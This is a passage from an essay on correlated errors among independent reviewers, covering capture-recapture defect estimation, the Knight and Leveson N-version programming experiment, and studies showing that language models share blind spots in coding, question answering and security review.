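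To test the method, researchers need a document whose defects they already know. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at a NASA centre. One document described a cash machine, another described a parking garage, and others described software for satellite ground support. Each contained 15 to 29 known defects. The inspectors worked alone, and the researchers then combined their results into every possible group of two to six.

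With two inspectors, the estimates fell short by a median of 36%, 45% or 52%, depending on the statistical model. The 45% figure comes from the model closest to the two-list formula. On the cash machine document, which had 29 defects, a 45% shortfall would mean an estimate of about 16. With three inspectors, the same models still fell short by 28% to 34%. Some other estimators came closer on average but occasionally gave totals several times too high.

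Briand and colleagues therefore advise against using the method with fewer than four inspectors. For larger groups, they recommend a model in which some defects can be harder to find than others. Few safety projects could follow this advice, since most have trouble paying for a second team.

Correcting the estimate for its usual shortfall may not make it reliable. If the hospital estimate were also 45% too low, the true total would be about 267 failures instead of 147. Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction, adjusting the estimate for each document using the errors on the others. The average error shrank, but the estimates for individual documents became more erratic, and many were still off by more than 20%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) reports better results from sorting defects into groups before estimating. But in Briand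 and colleagues' account of that experiment, one way of sorting still gave too low a total and another too high.

Asking inspectors to guess what share of the defects they found may work about as well as using overlap. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of such guesses was zero, but they would not rely on guesses alone, because nobody else can check how an inspector arrived at one.

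These tests probably overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers knew about each defect because someone had noticed it, either while writing the document or later in development, so a defect that nobody ever noticed could not count against the estimate.

### Hazards that no team can find

Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, including 20 that no team can find. Perhaps all the teams work from a diagram that leaves out a pipe, or nobody in the industry has seen that kind of accident. Each team independently finds 60 of the other 80 hazards, or 75%.

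Two such teams will share 80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45 hazards and list 75 distinct ones. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, which correctly counts the hazards that teams can find but leaves out the other 20. The plant's managers would conclude that about 5 hazards remained unlisted, when 25 did.

Adding more teams would not help much. If each team independently found 60% of all hazards, three teams would miss only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of them. But in the invented plant, three teams find 80 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 79 hazards.

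| Number of teams | Hazards found when 20 are out of reach | Hazards found if independence held for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 94 |
| 5 | 80 | 99 |

Shared blind spots also make the teams look more thorough by raising the overlap between them. In the invented plant, two teams overlap by 45/75, or 60%, but the figure would be 36/84, or 43%, if the teams' findings were independent. A manager who treated high overlap as a sign of completeness would therefore be most reassured when the teams had the most in common.

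### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers have tested on a large scale whether separate teams share blind spots. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. A vote among three versions fails only if two of them produce the same error at the same time.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared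 the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To find out how often programs should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson used each one's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇:

- The probability that none fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).
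- The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all the programs.
- The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs, by the calculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, which chance could not explain. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

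About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, the common faults all involved programs from both universities, so attending different universities didn't prevent students from making the same mistakes.

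Some proponents of N-version programming attacked these findings. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and complained of inaccurate statements about their work. Several objections seem reasonable. The programmers were students, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and all the students worked from the same specification. Knight and Leveson had anticipated these points in the original paper. The student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program that shared several faults with others. The researchers had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, and they did not think the specification caused any of the common faults.

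They concluded that voting may give less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works, and they said that other programs might behave differently. The researcher Les Hatton later argued that several versions could still be worth having even if their failures were not independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

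The students who forgot the 180 degrees made a mistake much like leaving a hazard off a list, though a programming fault is not the same as a missed hazard. Anyone who compared only the programs containing that fault would have seen them agree. Knight and Leveson mention proposals to test safety software this way, by running two versions and accepting any output on which they agree.

### Correlated errors among language models

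Language models have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson blamed programmers' misunderstandings of geometry and rounding.

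Changing the programming language made almost no difference. According to Shape of Code, programs written in the same language failed together on 424 to 426 inputs, depending on the language. There were only 429 inputs in total, so these must be nearly the same inputs for each language.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups would have been below one. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the rest must have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. A developer without a reference program could not tell which kind of group they had.

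A clearer specification would probably reduce joint failures but not eliminate them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems, which have precise specifications and one correct behaviour. Voting among five programs from different models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

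Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. That baseline is somewhat too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the correlation was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they may all share a larger proportion of them.

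The same problem appears in legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of this gap must come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a user without the answer key has no way to know which one.

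The closest evidence to hazard analysis comes from security reviews, where a reviewer has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, had eight models review 265 real changes that had each introduced a known security flaw into software such as Firefox. The best model found 78% of the flaws. If the models had missed flaws independently, fewer than one flaw would be expected to escape all eight, but 23 did. The four best models together found 241 flaws, and the other four found only one more.

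Yang and colleagues can't tell whether these 23 flaws were especially hard, whether the models' training data had the same gaps, or whether the judge model that marked the answers was too strict. For most of the flaws, at least four models reported something, but none gave an explanation that the judge accepted.

Their figures also allow a test of the two-list formula on AI reviewers. The estimates below use the number of flaws each reviewer found and the number both found.

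| Reviewers | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | Actual total | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 and 148 | 144 | 208 | 265 | 2 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, with and without a security plugin | 126 and 148 | 117 | 159 | 265 | 2 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with and without a security harness | 212 and 192 | 181 | 225 | 260 | 2 | 37 |

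A developer using any of these pairs would have concluded that about two flaws remained. Pairs of models from different companies would probably give better estimates, because each pair here uses either the same model twice or two models from one company. But developers often ask the same model to check again, and the formula is badly misleading in that case.

Changing the method exposed some flaws that changing the model had not. The security harness, a program that directs how the model searches, completed 22 of the 23 reviews in which every model had failed. Using it, Claude Opus 5.5 found six of the flaws that every model had missed, but a developer would have to read between 14 and 32 findings in each of the six successful reports.

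### When merging lists helps

Several versions of a program need a vote because they have to produce one output, but a hazard list can include every team's entries. Keeping only the shared entries would be a mistake. It would have discarded 66 of the London hospitals' 83 failures. Merging works best when someone can check each entry separately, because a hazard can be real even if only one team thought of it. False or trivial entries also end up on the merged list, so the work of checking grows with every team.

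Repeating a review helps, and using a different reviewer each time helps slightly more. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 known security flaws. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. All forty runs in which the models received background information, taken together, still missed 11 flaws.

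Merging the teams' results can't recover a hazard they all missed, so later reviewers should start from something the earlier ones didn't have, such as incident reports or an independently drawn diagram. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways that several components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the components differ.

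Engineers can also compare whole specifications before anyone builds from them. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues in which engineers used mathematical methods to check two independent specifications, both written in a formal language, for consistency. They repaired the faults they found before writing the programs. In another experiment, one person wrote three specifications in different languages. Knight and Leveson regard these as independent only in their syntax, because the same misunderstanding could appear in all three.

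Ratings are harder to merge, because a hazard needs a single severity in the end. Averaging helps only to the extent that the teams' errors are unrelated. If the errors of k teams have a typical size s and a correlation r with one another, the typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r) / k)

If the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two teams' ratings reduces the typical error by 13%, and averaging any number of teams reduces it by at most 29%. If every team assumes that a nurse will notice a mistake, averaging does not remove that assumption. The teams may also have rated different things, such as the defence contractors' two designs, and the average could then be wrong for both.

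Merging specifications helps even less when the teams' values conflict. If one team's specification for the driverless pod requires the hardest possible braking and another's limits how hard it can brake, the pod cannot meet both requirements in a merged specification. A third team would only add support to one side. Someone with the authority to impose risk on passengers must decide how much they should bear for the sake of pedestrians before the engineers can write the requirement.
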